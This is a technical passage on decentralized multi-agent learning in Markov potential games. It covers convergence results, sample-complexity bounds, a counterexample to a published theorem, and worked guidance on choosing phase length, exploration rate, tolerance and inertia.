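The whole game has an exact potential if all players always receive the same payoffs as each other. It also has one if each state's one-shot game has an exact potential and actions don't affect the transitions. The random sequence of states then doesn't depend on what the players do, so Φ is the expected discounted sum of the states' potentials along that sequence.

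A Markov potential game can contain a state where the players' interests are directly opposed. Suppose two players' payoffs in one round add up to a constant, and in the next round each receives the other's earlier payoff divided by γ. Both players then have the same discounted total over the two rounds. So the whole game can have a potential even when one of its states, taken alone, does not.

### Taking turns to improve

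Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, give a method that follows an improvement path directly. It is called Nash coordinate ascent. Play consists of episodes of H rounds, all starting from the same state, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and no discounting. A policy may depend on the round as well as the state. The method starts with any deterministic joint policy and repeats these steps:

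1. All players follow the current joint policy for many episodes and estimate their values.
2. Each player in turn looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs fixed. It runs a learning algorithm for a single decision maker, which returns a deterministic policy.
3. The players test each new policy against the others' current policies for more episodes and estimate how much its owner would gain.
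4. If the largest estimated gain exceeds ε/2, the player with that gain adopts its new policy. If not, the method stops.

If every estimated gain is within ε/4 of the true gain, a player that switches truly gains at least ε/4. If Φ also lies between 0 and Φmax, the earlier bound on the length of improvement paths allows at most 4Φmax/ε switches.

When the method stops, no player's true gain from switching to its new policy exceeds 3ε/4. If each new policy is within ε/4 of a best reply, no player can gain more than ε by changing policy, so the result is a deterministic ε-equilibrium. Song and colleagues prove that the method finds such an equilibrium with any desired probability below 1.

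In a game with three players, two actions per player, five states and episodes of ten rounds, each player has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. Φmax is at most the number of players times the episode length, or 3 × 10 = 30, so for ε = 0.5 the players need at most 240 switches.

The total number of episodes is at most of order

Φmax × H³ × S × (A₁ + … + Aₘ) / ε³,

where Aᵢ is player i's number of actions, leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when ε is small. Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from learning each new policy accurately enough, and the third comes from the number of switches. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

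The bound depends on the sum of the players' action counts, whereas the number of action profiles is the product of those counts. Song and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without a potential, every method needs exponentially many samples in the number of players to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium in some games, even one-shot games with two actions per player. They also prove that any method for finding a pure approximate equilibrium in Markov potential games needs at least on the order of H² × (A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² episodes in the worst case. The bound for Nash coordinate ascent grows as 1/ε³ rather than 1/ε², and they leave open how much of this gap a better method or a better lower bound could close.

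The drawback is that the players must coordinate. They follow a schedule for who learns when, and somebody compares their estimated gains. The comparison isn't essential, since the same argument works if any player with an estimated gain above ε/2 switches. But the players still have to take turns and recognise when nobody wants to switch, which independent learners can't arrange without communication.

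### Fast estimates and slow policies

*Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* does without turns and phases. Like the two-timescale algorithm of Leslie and Collins, it has every player change its policy much more slowly than its estimates. Each player stores a table of estimates qᵢ and a policy πᵢ. After playing a in state s, receiving a payoff and moving to s′, it sets

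qᵢ(s, a) := qᵢ(s, a) + α × (payoff + γ Σ_b πᵢ(s′, b) qᵢ(s′, b) − qᵢ(s, a)).

The sum over b estimates the value of following the player's current policy πᵢ from s′, whereas ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of playing optimally from there. The entry qᵢ(s, a) therefore estimates the value of playing a once in s and then following πᵢ.

The player also moves its policy in state s part of the way towards its best-looking action:

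πᵢ(s) := πᵢ(s) + β × (bᵢ(s) − πᵢ(s)),

where bᵢ(s) puts all the probability on an action with the highest estimate. The estimate's step α depends on how often the player has played a in s, and the policy's step β on how often the players have visited s. In each round, the player follows πᵢ with probability 1 − θᵢ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random.

The convergence theorem makes three main assumptions:

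- The policy steps shrink faster than the estimate steps, so that β/α tends to zero, but both kinds of step sum to infinity. Different players' steps may differ, but their ratios must stay within fixed limits.
- Play can start in any state with positive probability.
- There is one joint action that, if the players repeated it forever, would take them from any state to any other without locking them into a regular rhythm.

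The third assumption is stricter than the reachability condition for the phase algorithm, which lets players use different joint actions along the way.

The proof uses the potential Φ, averaged over the starting states, as its rising function. The policies change so slowly that the estimates have time to catch up with their true values Qᵢ(s, a). In the limiting equation, the potential then changes at the rate

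dΦ/dt = Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢ(s) × [max_a Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ_a πᵢ(s, a) Qᵢ(s, a)].

The weight wᵢ(s) is positive and grows with how often play visits s and how fast player i updates its policy there. The bracketed term is the most player i could gain by deviating for one round in state s. It is never negative, so Φ never falls. If every bracketed term is zero, no player can gain by deviating once in any state, and the theory of Markov decision problems implies that none can gain by changing its whole policy either. Φ therefore stops rising only at a Nash equilibrium.

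However, the proof in the October 2023 version of the paper has a gap. It computes Qᵢ as if the other players followed their policies exactly, although they also make random trials at rates θ that never shrink. These trials therefore bias the estimates in the same way as in repeated games. The following variant of the earlier game with a penalty of −30 has a single state, and both players receive the payoff shown.

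| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | −30 |
| Row plays B | 0 | −1 |

Column always does better with A, and Row's best reply to A is A, so (A, A) is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players have an exploration rate of θ = 0.1. Column's policy moves towards A, but Column still plays B in 5% of rounds. Row then earns an average of −0.55 from A and −0.05 from B, so its policy moves towards B. The policies settle at (B, A), where Row could raise the common payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. The theorem as stated is therefore false for this game when θ = 0.1. Row would settle on A if Column's θ were below about 0.067.

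### Rates for policy-gradient methods

The two-timescale theorem gives no rate of convergence, but researchers have proved many rates for policy-gradient methods. In these methods, each player repeatedly changes its policy a little in the direction that raises its own value fastest. In a Markov potential game, that is also the direction in which the player can raise Φ fastest, so players who all do this at once raise Φ together. Leonardos and colleagues show that at least one of the first O(1/ε²) joint policies is an ε-equilibrium if players know the exact directions, and that estimating the directions from play raises the number to O(1/ε⁶). *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removes the explicit dependence on the number of states from the exact-direction bound. It also shows that O(1/ε⁵) samples are enough when a linear formula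 replaces the table of values. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of O(1/ε) iterations for a rescaled gradient, but this rate holds only after an initial period and requires exact values and a persistent gap between the best and second-best actions. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2 in the best of these results and by 64 in the worst, compared with 8 for Nash coordinate ascent. Unlike Nash coordinate ascent, these methods may end at mixed policies.

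### Approximate potentials

Few real systems meet the definition of a Markov potential game exactly. In a Markov α-potential game, a player's gain from changing its policy alone may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. For example, if Rowena's payoff at ULL in the three-player test game rises from 5 to 6, the game no longer has an exact potential. The old potential is then wrong by 1 for one of Rowena's switches, and the four-step test shows that any function must be wrong by at least 1/4 for some player's switch. Some function is never wrong by more than 1/4, so the one-shot game has α = 1/4.

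Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, bounds the Nash regret of players who observe the state and their own costs but not one another's actions. To compute this regret, take the most that any player could gain in each round by changing its policy alone, and average over T rounds. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

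- T^(−1/4) plus fixed error terms, if players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples;
- T^(−2/15) plus similar fixed terms, if they update after every round, each changing its policy only in the state just visited.

Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors. Cutting the first term to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds when players hold their policies fixed, and about 30 million times as many when they update every round. The second result is still notable for giving a finite-time bound without phases, resets or communication. Neither bound includes the factor, common in policy-gradient bounds, that grows when play rarely starts in states that good policies visit often.

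The fixed terms, which don't shrink as T grows, account for α, any lasting bias in the players' estimates, and how much one player's action can change the next state's probabilities. So even in an exact Markov potential game with unbiased estimates, the general bound doesn't tend to zero if individual players influence the transitions. A small average also doesn't imply that the final policies are close to equilibrium, only that some of the policies along the way were.

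The results cover congestion games in which each resource has its own changing state, such as machines whose speed varies while players send them jobs. In games where Φ is the discounted sum of a function of states and actions, α appears in the bound only once, as an added term.

### Players with separate states

In some games, each player has a state that no other player can affect. For example, a robot's position may depend only on its own moves, although its payoff depends on where the other robots are. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies players who see only their own states and payoffs and don't know how their actions change their states. The game need not have a potential function, and players care about their average payoff per round instead of a discounted sum.

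A player's regret is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned on average, against the others' play, than the player did. After an initial period, each player's regret is with high probability at most of order T^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the size of each player's own state space rather than on the much larger number of joint states.

This is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. Meeting it makes the overall record of play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player would have gained much by committing to one policy in advance. In the matching game, one of Column's two actions must come up in at least half of the rounds, so this ensures only that the players match in about half of the rounds or more, and they would already match in about half by flipping coins.

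The paper also proves that the policies themselves converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only for games that are variationally stable. Roughly, this means that from any joint policy, the players' incentives taken together point towards one particular equilibrium. The matching game can't meet this condition because it has two strict equilibria, and neither can any other potential game with more than one.

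*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* keeps the separate states but adds a potential, whose change must equal the change in a player's payoff when that player alone changes its state, action or both. Players see only noisy signals of their own states, so a good policy may depend on a player's whole history of signals and actions. The paper therefore limits players to their latest m signals and the actions between them.

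Ignoring older signals costs little if their influence fades quickly. The paper assumes that each new signal shrinks any disagreement between two beliefs about the current state by at least a factor of 1 − ρ. In episodes of H rounds, a window of length m then changes a policy's value by at most

4H² × (1 − ρ)^(m−1).

With H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, a window of 20 signals limits this error to 0.08, out of a maximum total payoff of 100. But with two possible signals and two actions, there are about 550 billion such windows, and a player must choose an action separately for each.

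Each player keeps its policy fixed for many episodes while it estimates the value of its actions, and then moves the policy part of the way towards the action with the highest estimate for each window. The theorem guarantees, with any desired probability below 1, that at least one of the resulting joint policies is an ε-equilibrium, even against players who remember everything. It requires that every signal has some minimum probability in every state, and that the learners' policies visit the windows that matter for best replies often enough. The number of samples needed grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but more slowly than an exponential, and it does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

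## Setting phase length, exploration, tolerance and inertia

The convergence theorem for the phase algorithm requires small enough exploration and tolerance, and long enough phases. In a repeated game with bounded payoffs, a designer who knows the smallest payoff gap can calculate numerical bounds for these conditions.

### The tolerance rule

At the end of a phase, a player lists every action whose estimate is within the tolerance d of the player's highest estimate. Suppose every estimate is within e of the action's true value against the other players' baselines. Let g be the smallest nonzero payoff gap between two actions of the same player.

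As the convergence proof requires, the list must include tied best replies, whose estimates can be 2e apart, and exclude inferior actions, whose estimates can come as close as g − 2e to the best. The tolerance must therefore satisfy

2e ≤ d < g − 2e.

Such a tolerance exists only if e is below g/4, and d = g/2 leaves the most room for error. Gao and colleagues analyze the algorithm with a stricter setting, in which players list actions within g/4 of the best estimate, so the errors must stay below g/8.

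The lower limit on the tolerance d matters only when a player has tied best replies. A generic game has no such ties, so d can be zero, and errors need only stay below g/2.

### A worked case

Three players have two actions each and receive payoffs between 0 and 1. The smallest gap is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, so every estimate must be within 0.05 of its true value, including both the bias from the other players' exploration and the sampling error.

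Each player explores with probability 0.01, choosing between its two actions with equal probability, so it leaves its baseline in 0.5% of rounds. A player's two opponents both play their baselines in 0.995², or about 99%, of rounds. In the other 1%, the payoff differs from the baseline payoff by at most 1. The bias is therefore at most about 0.01, which leaves 0.04 for sampling error.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. The mean of m independent payoffs between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by s or more with probability at most

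2 exp(−2ms²).

The three players have six estimates in total. To kethe total probability of a miss at 5%, we need 6 × 2 exp(−2m × 0.04²) = 0.05, which gives m = ln(240)/0.0032, or about 1,700 trials of each action. A player tries its non-baseline action only once in 200 plays on average, so a phase needs about 340,000 plays. Because the number of trials varies by chance, a phase of about 370,000 plays makes it very likely that every player tries each action 1,700 times.

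A closer calculation gives a shorter phase. With two actions, the list depends only on the difference between the two estimates, and an error of up to 0.1 in that difference is allowed. Bias accounts for at most 0.02 of this allowance, and the baseline action's estimate has almost no noise because the player tries that action in nearly every round, so about 90,000 plays are enough for the same 5%.

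Hoeffding's inequality also allows for very noisy payoffs. If the payoffs have no noise of their own, they vary only in the 1% of rounds when an opponent leaves its baseline. Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance, then reduces the number of trials needed from 1,700 to about 160, or 32,000 plays.

All these figures apply to estimates that are sample means. With step sizes of 1/n^0.51, which also meet the two summation conditions, an estimate after 1,700 trials is about as noisy as the mean of 90 payoffs.

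### Choosing the exploration rate

More exploration gives a player more trials of its non-baseline action but also increases the bias in the other players' estimates. The table repeats the Hoeffding calculation for different exploration rates.

| Exploration rate | Bias | Left for sampling error | Trials of each action | Plays per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 1,200 | 1,200,000 |
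| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 1,700 | 340,000 |
| 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 2,500 | 290,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 6,700 | 450,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 25,000 | 1,300,000 |

Above a rate of about 0.051, the bias bound alone exceeds 0.05, and the calculation gives no guarantee for any phase length.

The bias here roughly equals the exploration rate ε, so the phase length is proportional to 1/(ε(0.05 − ε)²). This is smallest when ε is a third of 0.05. In a repeated game, a designer should therefore allot about a third of the permitted error to bias and the rest to sampling error.

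With more players, each must explore less to keep the total bias the same. Ten players with the same gap and tolerance would need about 1.6 million plays per phase at the best exploration rate.

### Failure probability and inertia

A 5% chance of a wrong list in each phase may be too high. If one best reply leads to an equilibrium from any profile and inertia is 1/2, the chance of making that move in a given phase is at least 1/16. The convergence proof then guarantees equilibrium only 54% of the time in the long run, as in the earlier example. Reducing the chance of a wrong list to 0.3% raises this to 95%. The phase lengthens only from 340,000 to about 520,000 plays, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that chance.

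Inertia also affects the guarantee. With n players and k actions each, the guaranteed chance of a particular move by one player is (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹/k, which is largest at λ = (n − 1)/n. For three players with two actions each, setting λ to 2/3 raises this chance from 1/16 to about 1/13.5.

For the ten drivers in the road game, raising inertia from 1/2 to 0.9 reduces the bound on the expected wait from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ phases to 1.8 × 10⁹. The actual expected wait, if all lists are correct, rises from 5.9 phases to about 7.3. The inertia that gives the best guarantee is not always the fastest in practice, because high inertia makes the moves by a single driver that the bound counts more likely but makes useful joint moves rarer.

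### When nobody knows the gap

Players who are still learning their payoffs can't reliably measure the gap g, because they can't distinguish a tie from a gap smaller than their sampling error.

The structure of the game sometimes sets a minimum difference between unequal costs. If all delays in a congestion game are whole minutes, any two different costs differ by at least one minute. In the road game, a tolerance of 0.5 then allows errors of up to 0.25. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the general bound on the bias is 0.40, which exceeds this limit. But each of the other nine drivers can change the expected delay by at most 0.005, so the actual bias is at most 0.045.

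Guessing a very small gap is safe but requires much longer phases. Halving g halves the allowable bias and sampling error, so the phase must be about eight times as long. In the worked case, reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the best phase length from 290,000 plays to about 2.4 million.

A designer can instead set d to the smallest gain worth pursuing. If all estimates are within e of their true values and every player's baseline is on its list, no player can gain more than d + 2e by switching alone, which is 0.2 in the worked case. The players may then stay at a profile that is only an approximate equilibrium, and Arslan and Yüksel's theorem does not cover that outcome.

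### A simulated prisoner's dilemma

Phases can be much shorter in practice than these calculations suggest. Arslan and Yüksel simulated their algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma with two states. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. The state indicates whether both players cooperated in the previous round, but it is wrong 30% of the time.

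Each player has four deterministic policies, so there are 16 joint policies. If the players value the future enough, two of these are equilibria: one in which both players always defect, and one in which each cooperates when the state indicates mutual cooperation and defects otherwise. From every joint policy, a sequence of strict best replies leads to one of these equilibria.

The players used an exploration rate of 0.1, an inertia of 0.5, a tolerance of zero and step sizes of 1/n^0.51. For each phase length, Arslan and Yüksel ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 starting points. In parallel, they ran the best-reply process with inertia, in which players know their best replies exactly.

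| Plays per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium | Share that match the exact process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Two of the 16 joint policies are equilibria, so policies chosen at random would be an equilibrium 12.5% of the time. With phases of 10 plays, the learners are at equilibrium only about twice as often as that. With phases of 10,000 plays or more, they are away from equilibrium for about two updates in 1,000, which may be the time they need to reach one from their starting points.

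With phases of 1,000 plays, the learners are almost always at an equilibrium but match the exact process only 69% of the time, probably because an early error can send them to the other equilibrium, where they stay. Phases long enough for the learners to reach some equilibrium may therefore be too short for them to follow the path that players with exact knowledge would take.

The theorem requires a positive tolerance, so it does not cover this simulation, which uses a tolerance of zero. That is harmless when no player is indifferent, but these results don't show that it would work in a game with ties.

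### A bound for games with a changing state

Arslan and Yüksel suggested that explicit phase lengths could come from known convergence rates for a single Q-learner. Gao and colleagues carried this out for games that are weakly acyclic under best replies . Their bound on the phase length T is

T ≥ (c/μ) × [1/((1 − γ)⁵e²) + M/(1 − γ)] × logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Meaning | Effect on the bound |
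|---|---|---|
| μ | Smallest long-run share of rounds in which any player takes a given action in a given state | Halving μ doubles the bound |
| e | Permitted sampling error, at most 1/16 of the smallest gap in long-run value | Halving e multiplies the first term by 4 |
| γ | Largest discount factor | Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 100,000 |
| M | Mixing time, the number of rounds after which the starting state hardly affects the current one | Doubling M doubles the second term |
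| Players, states, actions, path length L and failure probability | | Only logarithmic, if μ and M stay the same |

The theorem shows that a suitable constant c exists but does not give its value. A designer can therefore use the bound to see how phase lengths scale, but not to calculate how many plays to use. The bound also assumes that players use a small constant step size within each phase and that the states don't cycle with a fixed period.

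In a repeated game, μ is the exploration rate ε divided by the number of actions k, and the first term has the same form as the Hoeffding calculation. With several states, μ can be far smaller. Suppose that any state can be reached from any other by some sequence of H joint actions, with probability at least κ if the players choose those actions. Each of the n players picks its part of a joint action with probability at least ε/k. Gao and colleagues conclude that

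μ ≥ κ(ε/k)^(nH+1).

With three players, two actions, an exploration rate of 0.01 and H = κ = 1, this guarantees only that the rarest action comes up about once in 1.6 billion rounds, compared with once in 200 in the repeated game. The bound on the mixing time also grows like (k/ε)^(nH), which enlarges the second term further. These figures describe a worst case in which players reach some state only when they all happen to explore in the right way. A designer who can measure how often play visits each state can use the first bound directly.

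Exploration also causes more bias when players care about the future, because it affects every later round as well. The bound on the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 the permitted exploration rate is about ten times smaller, all else equal.

Gao and colleagues also bound the number of phases. If η is the probability of a wrong list in a block of L phases and q is the guaranteed chance of reaching equilibrium in a block with correct lists, their bound is

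L × [(1 − η)²q − η²] / (η × [η + (1 − η)q]²).

With L = 1, q = 1/16 and η = 0.003, the published bound gives about 4,900 phases for a 95% chance of being at equilibrium. The inequality behind that bound implies that far fewer are enough. It multiplies the distance between the lower bound on the probability of equilibrium and its limit by (1 − η)(1 − q), or 0.935, in each block, so the lower bound is as close to the limit as the proof requires after only 86 phases. At 520,000 plays per phase, the worked case needs about 45 million plays, compared with 2.5 billion under the published bound.

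The paper's own experiment is less informative about these bounds. Two players move a token on a three-by-three grid, one vertically and the other horizontally, and each loses 1 per round until the token reaches a corner. With phases of 200 plays, all 50 runs visited an equilibrium at least once when there were 20 or more phases, but this does not show that the policies stayed there. The token also can't leave a corner once it reaches one, so the game as described doesn't meet the theorem's reachability condition.

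### Phases that are not synchronised

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* lets players choose their own phase lengths and uses constant learning rates so that they quickly discard outdated payoffs.

Suppose a player has tried an action 1,000 times when an opponent changes strategy. The player needs 9,000 new trials of that action before the old payoffs make up only 10% of its estimate if it uses sample means, but only 28 if it uses a constant step size of 0.08.

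The disadvantage of a constant step α is that the noise in the estimate never disappears. The estimate is eventually about as noisy as a mean of (2 − α)/α payoffs, which is only 24 payoffs for α = 0.08. To match the noise of a mean of 1,700 trials, as in the worked case, α must be about 0.0012. The player then needs about 3,900 trials to reduce the weight of old payoffs to 1%. This takes about 780,000 plays, during which the others' baselines must not change.

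Inertia provides such quiet periods. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, in *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning in Stochastic Games*, describe inertia as a random coordination mechanism. Their proof groups the players' updates into bursts. If every phase lasts between T and RT rounds, at least T/n rounds without updates separate consecutive bursts, and no player updates more than R + 1 times in a burst. Three players would need phases of at least 2.3 million plays to guarantee a gap of 780,000 plays between bursts.

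Players also have more chances to make an unwanted switch. With three players, two actions, an inertia of 1/2 and R = 3, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 17 million chance of a suitable move in each burst, compared with 1 in 16 for synchronised phases. These are lower bounds on the probabilities and don't predict how long players actually wait.

The theorem still guarantees only that equilibrium has high probability at late times, not that the baselines eventually stop changing. Players may draw their phase lengths at random, but the lengths must not depend on what happens during play, so the theorem does not cover a player that extends a phase because its estimates look unsettled.

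A simulation in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* did much better than these limits suggest. Two players chose between two actions in a game with a low-cost and a high-cost state. Choosing the same action always cost less in the current round, but in the high-cost state, choosing different actions was much more likely to return the players to the low-cost state. So at equilibrium, they matched actions in the low-cost state and mismatched in the high-cost state.

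Each player drew its phase lengths at random from 5,000 to 15,000 rounds and used an exploration rate of 0.05, an inertia of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.08. At the start, 26% of 500 runs were at equilibrium, close to the 25% expected from random policies. This share rose to 62% after 10,000 rounds, 97% after 30,000 and 98% after 40,000, by which point players had completed about four phases on average.

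### Symptoms, causes and checks

A designer who can record the players' baselines, estimates and lists can use the following checks when learners fail to settle.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A player keeps switching between two actions with similar estimates | The actions are tied and the tolerance is less than twice the error | Fix the other players' baselines and see whether the order of the two estimates changes from phase to phase |
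| Baselines change often, even from a known equilibrium | Phases are too short | Double the phase length and see whether changes become rarer |
| Changes continue however long the phases are | Exploration biases the estimates, or best replies cycle with no way out | Halve the exploration rate and at least double the phase length; if nothing improves, check the game for weak acyclicity |
| Players keep switching at the same time and undo each other's gains | Inertia is too low | Raise inertia towards (n − 1)/n |
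| Baselines stay fixed although a player could gain by switching | The tolerance exceeds the payoff gap, or inertia is too high | See whether the player's baseline is on its list; if it is, reduce the tolerance, and if not, reduce inertia |
| Some estimates hardly change during a phase | The player rarely visits that state or tries that action | Count the trials of each action in each state |
| An action's average payoff differs between the first and second half of a phase | Another player changed its baseline, or the payoffs themselves are changing | Compare the times of all players' updates, then repeat the phase with every baseline fixed |
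| Separate runs settle on different profiles | The game has several equilibria | Test every single-player switch from each profile; if none raises the mover's payoff, the learners are working correctly |

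## Learning joint-action values when others' moves are visible

The phase algorithm keeps baselines fixed because an independent learner's estimates become outdated when another player changes its policy. Players who see one another's actions can avoid this problem by learning a separate value for each action profile, because a profile's mean payoff stays the same whatever the other players are learning.

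On this basis, Chapman and colleagues (2013) prove that two variants of Q-learning reach a pure equilibrium in generic potential games with unknown, noisy payoffs. The players don't need phases, a tolerance, or knowledge of the smallest payoff gap. But every player must see everyone's actions after each round, so the result does not cover independent learners.

### Visiting every profile

After each round, every player updates its estimate for the profile just played, using the usual averaging rule. Each payoff is a fixed mean plus independent noise with mean zero and bounded variance. The step size depends on how often the players have chosen that profile, so the estimates converge to the true means if the players visit every profile infinitely often.

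A single learner can try every action infinitely often by exploring with probability 1/t in round t. This rate is too low for several players, because they can't coordinate when they explore. If each player in the matching game explores with probability 1/t, both explore in round t with probability 1/t². The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, so the players may stop visiting a profile that requires both to explore.

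Chapman and colleagues therefore have each of the N players explore with probability of order t^(−1/N). The probability that all N explore at once is then of order 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity over time, so the players visit every profile infinitely often.

However, these joint trials can be extremely rare. Suppose each player in the three-player test game of Rowena, Colin and Matt explores with probability t^(−1/3)/8 in round t and then picks one of two actions at random. All three pick a given profile this way with probability 1/(4,096t), so the expected number of such visits in the first trillion rounds is less than 0.01. The players visit most profiles much more often than that, because a player needs to explore only if their usual action differs from their action in the profile.

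### Choosing replies from the learned values

A player with accurate values still has to predict what the others will do. Chapman and colleagues use two prediction rules from Peyton Young's work.

In adaptive play, which Young introduced in 1993, each player remembers the last m profiles, samples k of them at random, and plays a best reply to the others' actions in the sample. Suppose two players in the matching game remember the profiles (A, B), (B, A) and (A, B), and each samples one of them. Row then plays A with probability 1/3 and Column with probability 2/3, so they match with probability 4/9. If they always replied to the latest round, they would swap actions forever and never match.

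Young proved that players who know their payoffs eventually repeat one strict equilibrium forever if the game is generic and weakly acyclic under best replies, and each player samples k of the last m rounds, with k at most m/(L + 2). L is again the length of the shortest best-reply path to an equilibrium from the joint action farthest from one. In the road game L is 5, so this condition requires each driver to remember at least seven times as many rounds as it samples.

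The other rule is better replies with inertia. A player repeats its last action with a fixed probability, which can be any value strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it switches to an action that would have earned more on average against the last m profiles, if there is one. This rule also works for games that are weakly acyclic only under better replies, and the designer doesn't need to know L.

The Q-learning versions use estimated values in place of true payoffs and add random exploration. In a game without ties, accurate enough estimates rank a player's replies to any profile correctly. With probability one, there is a finite round after which all the estimates are this accurate. The players can't tell when that round has passed, but from then on the proof treats them as if they knew their payoffs. The remaining step is to show that players who know their payoffs and explore less over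 time reach an equilibrium.

### Why the proof slows exploration further

Chapman and colleagues treat the last m profiles as the state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next-state probabilities depend only on the current state. If the exploration rate stayed constant, the chain would have a single long-run distribution. Young showed that, as the rate tends to zero, this distribution concentrates on histories of one strict equilibrium repeated m times.

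But the exploration rate falls from round to round, so the players might never come close to the long-run distribution for the current rate. The proof rules this out by showing that the probabilities of later profiles no longer depend on the initial history.

If all N players explore in m consecutive rounds, their mN random actions replace the whole memory. After fewer than m rounds, at least one old profile remains, so players who started with different histories may still have different memories. If each player explores with probability of order t^(−1/(mN)), all of them explore throughout a block of m rounds with probability of order 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity over the blocks. With exploration of order t^(−1/N), the probability would be of order t^(−m), and the sum would be finite for any m above 1.

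The chain then converges to the limit of the long-run distributions, so the probability that the players are at a Nash equilibrium tends to one. Because exploration dies out, this result covers the actions the players take, whereas Arslan and Yüksel's settling result covers only baselines. But the players need not settle at a single equilibrium. Chapman and colleagues note that the players keep moving between strict equilibria but stay at each for longer and longer.

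The slower schedule can make exploration fall extremely slowly.

| Players | Memory | Exploration falls like | Rounds needed to halve exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any, if only the values must converge | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 3 | 3 | t^(−1/9) | 512 times as many |
| 3 | 8 | t^(−1/24) | 17 million times as many |
| 10 | 3 | t^(−1/30) | 1.1 billion times as many |

With a memory of 3 and an initial exploration rate of 1/8, the three players of the test game need about 280 billion rounds before all three follow their intended actions 99% of the time. The theorem allows a lower initial rate, but dividing the rate by 10 makes visits that require three simultaneous trials 1,000 times rarer.

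### Is the slower schedule necessary?

A designer who doesn't care which equilibrium the players reach can probably use the faster schedule. The following argument for better replies with inertia is an inference, not a published theorem.

Suppose the estimates already rank replies to every profile correctly, and time is divided into sufficiently long blocks of fixed length. In a block without exploration, the players have at least some fixed chance p of filling their memories with a strict equilibrium. Through inertia, they can all repeat their actions until they remember only one profile. They can then follow an improvement path one player at a time, keeping their actions unchanged for m rounds after each switch.

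The phase algorithm's lower bound on the probability of equilibrium then applies here, with p replacing pᴸ and δ, the probability that anybody explores during a block, replacing the probability of a wrong list. Since δ tends to zero, the probability that the players' memories contain only one strict equilibrium tends to one, however quickly δ falls. Exploration therefore only has to be frequent enough for the values to converge, and t^(−1/N) achieves that. The slower schedule also guarantees that the long-run odds of the different equilibria don't depend on where the players start.

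A designer can also avoid the overhead by using better replies with a one-round memory, because the two schedules are then the same.

The joint-action learner of Claus and Boutilier, which replies to the frequencies of all past actions, also needs only the faster schedule. *Convergent learning algorithms for potential games with unknown noisy rewards* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2011) proves that the players' beliefs about one another then converge to a connected set of Nash equilibria in any potential game, including non-generic ones. As the values converge and exploration fades, the players' choices become nearly best replies to those beliefs, and an earlier theorem by Leslie and Collins shows that fictitious play still converges with such vanishing errors. As with ordinary fictitious play, this doesn't guarantee that players reach a pure equilibrium.

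### What happens when there are ties

The convergence theorems assume a generic game, but Chapman and colleagues test their methods on the game of Rowena, Colin and Matt, which has ties. Their broad definition of a generic game may still include it, because small payoff changes neither remove its two pure equilibria nor create new ones. However, the proof also assumes that accurate estimates always give the same best replies as the true payoffs. This assumption fails when two payoffs tie, because noise then determines which estimate is higher.

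Even when no two actions have equal payoffs against any single profile of the other players' actions, their average payoffs over several sampled rounds can also tie. Suppose Row in the matching game samples two rounds, and Column played A in one and B in the other. Both of Row's actions then have a true average payoff of 1/2, but Row's estimates of these averages will usually differ slightly. Row's choice therefore depends on its estimation errors, so the players don't behave exactly as if they knew their payoffs.

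The block argument avoids both problems for better replies with inertia. It uses only moves that raise a player's payoff against one repeated profile, and inertia means that every other player has a chance to keep their current action. In the test game, one such move is enough to reach a strict equilibrium from any other profile.

### The three-player experiment

Chapman and colleagues generated 50 scenarios of the test game and ran each method 50 times in each, for 800 plays. They added noise drawn uniformly between −z and z, and chose z at random between 5 and 10 for each scenario. The highest mean payoff in the game is 5, so a single observation could be badly misleading.

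The paper proposes three methods: adaptive play, better replies and regret matching. Adaptive play used a memory of 8 and samples of 2, and better replies used a memory of 3 and an inertia of 0.3. In regret matching, the more a player regrets not having played an action in the past, the more likely the player is to switch to it. Regret matching has a weaker guarantee, because it leads only to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a random signal may coordinate the players' actions, and no player gains by departing from the action assigned by its signal.

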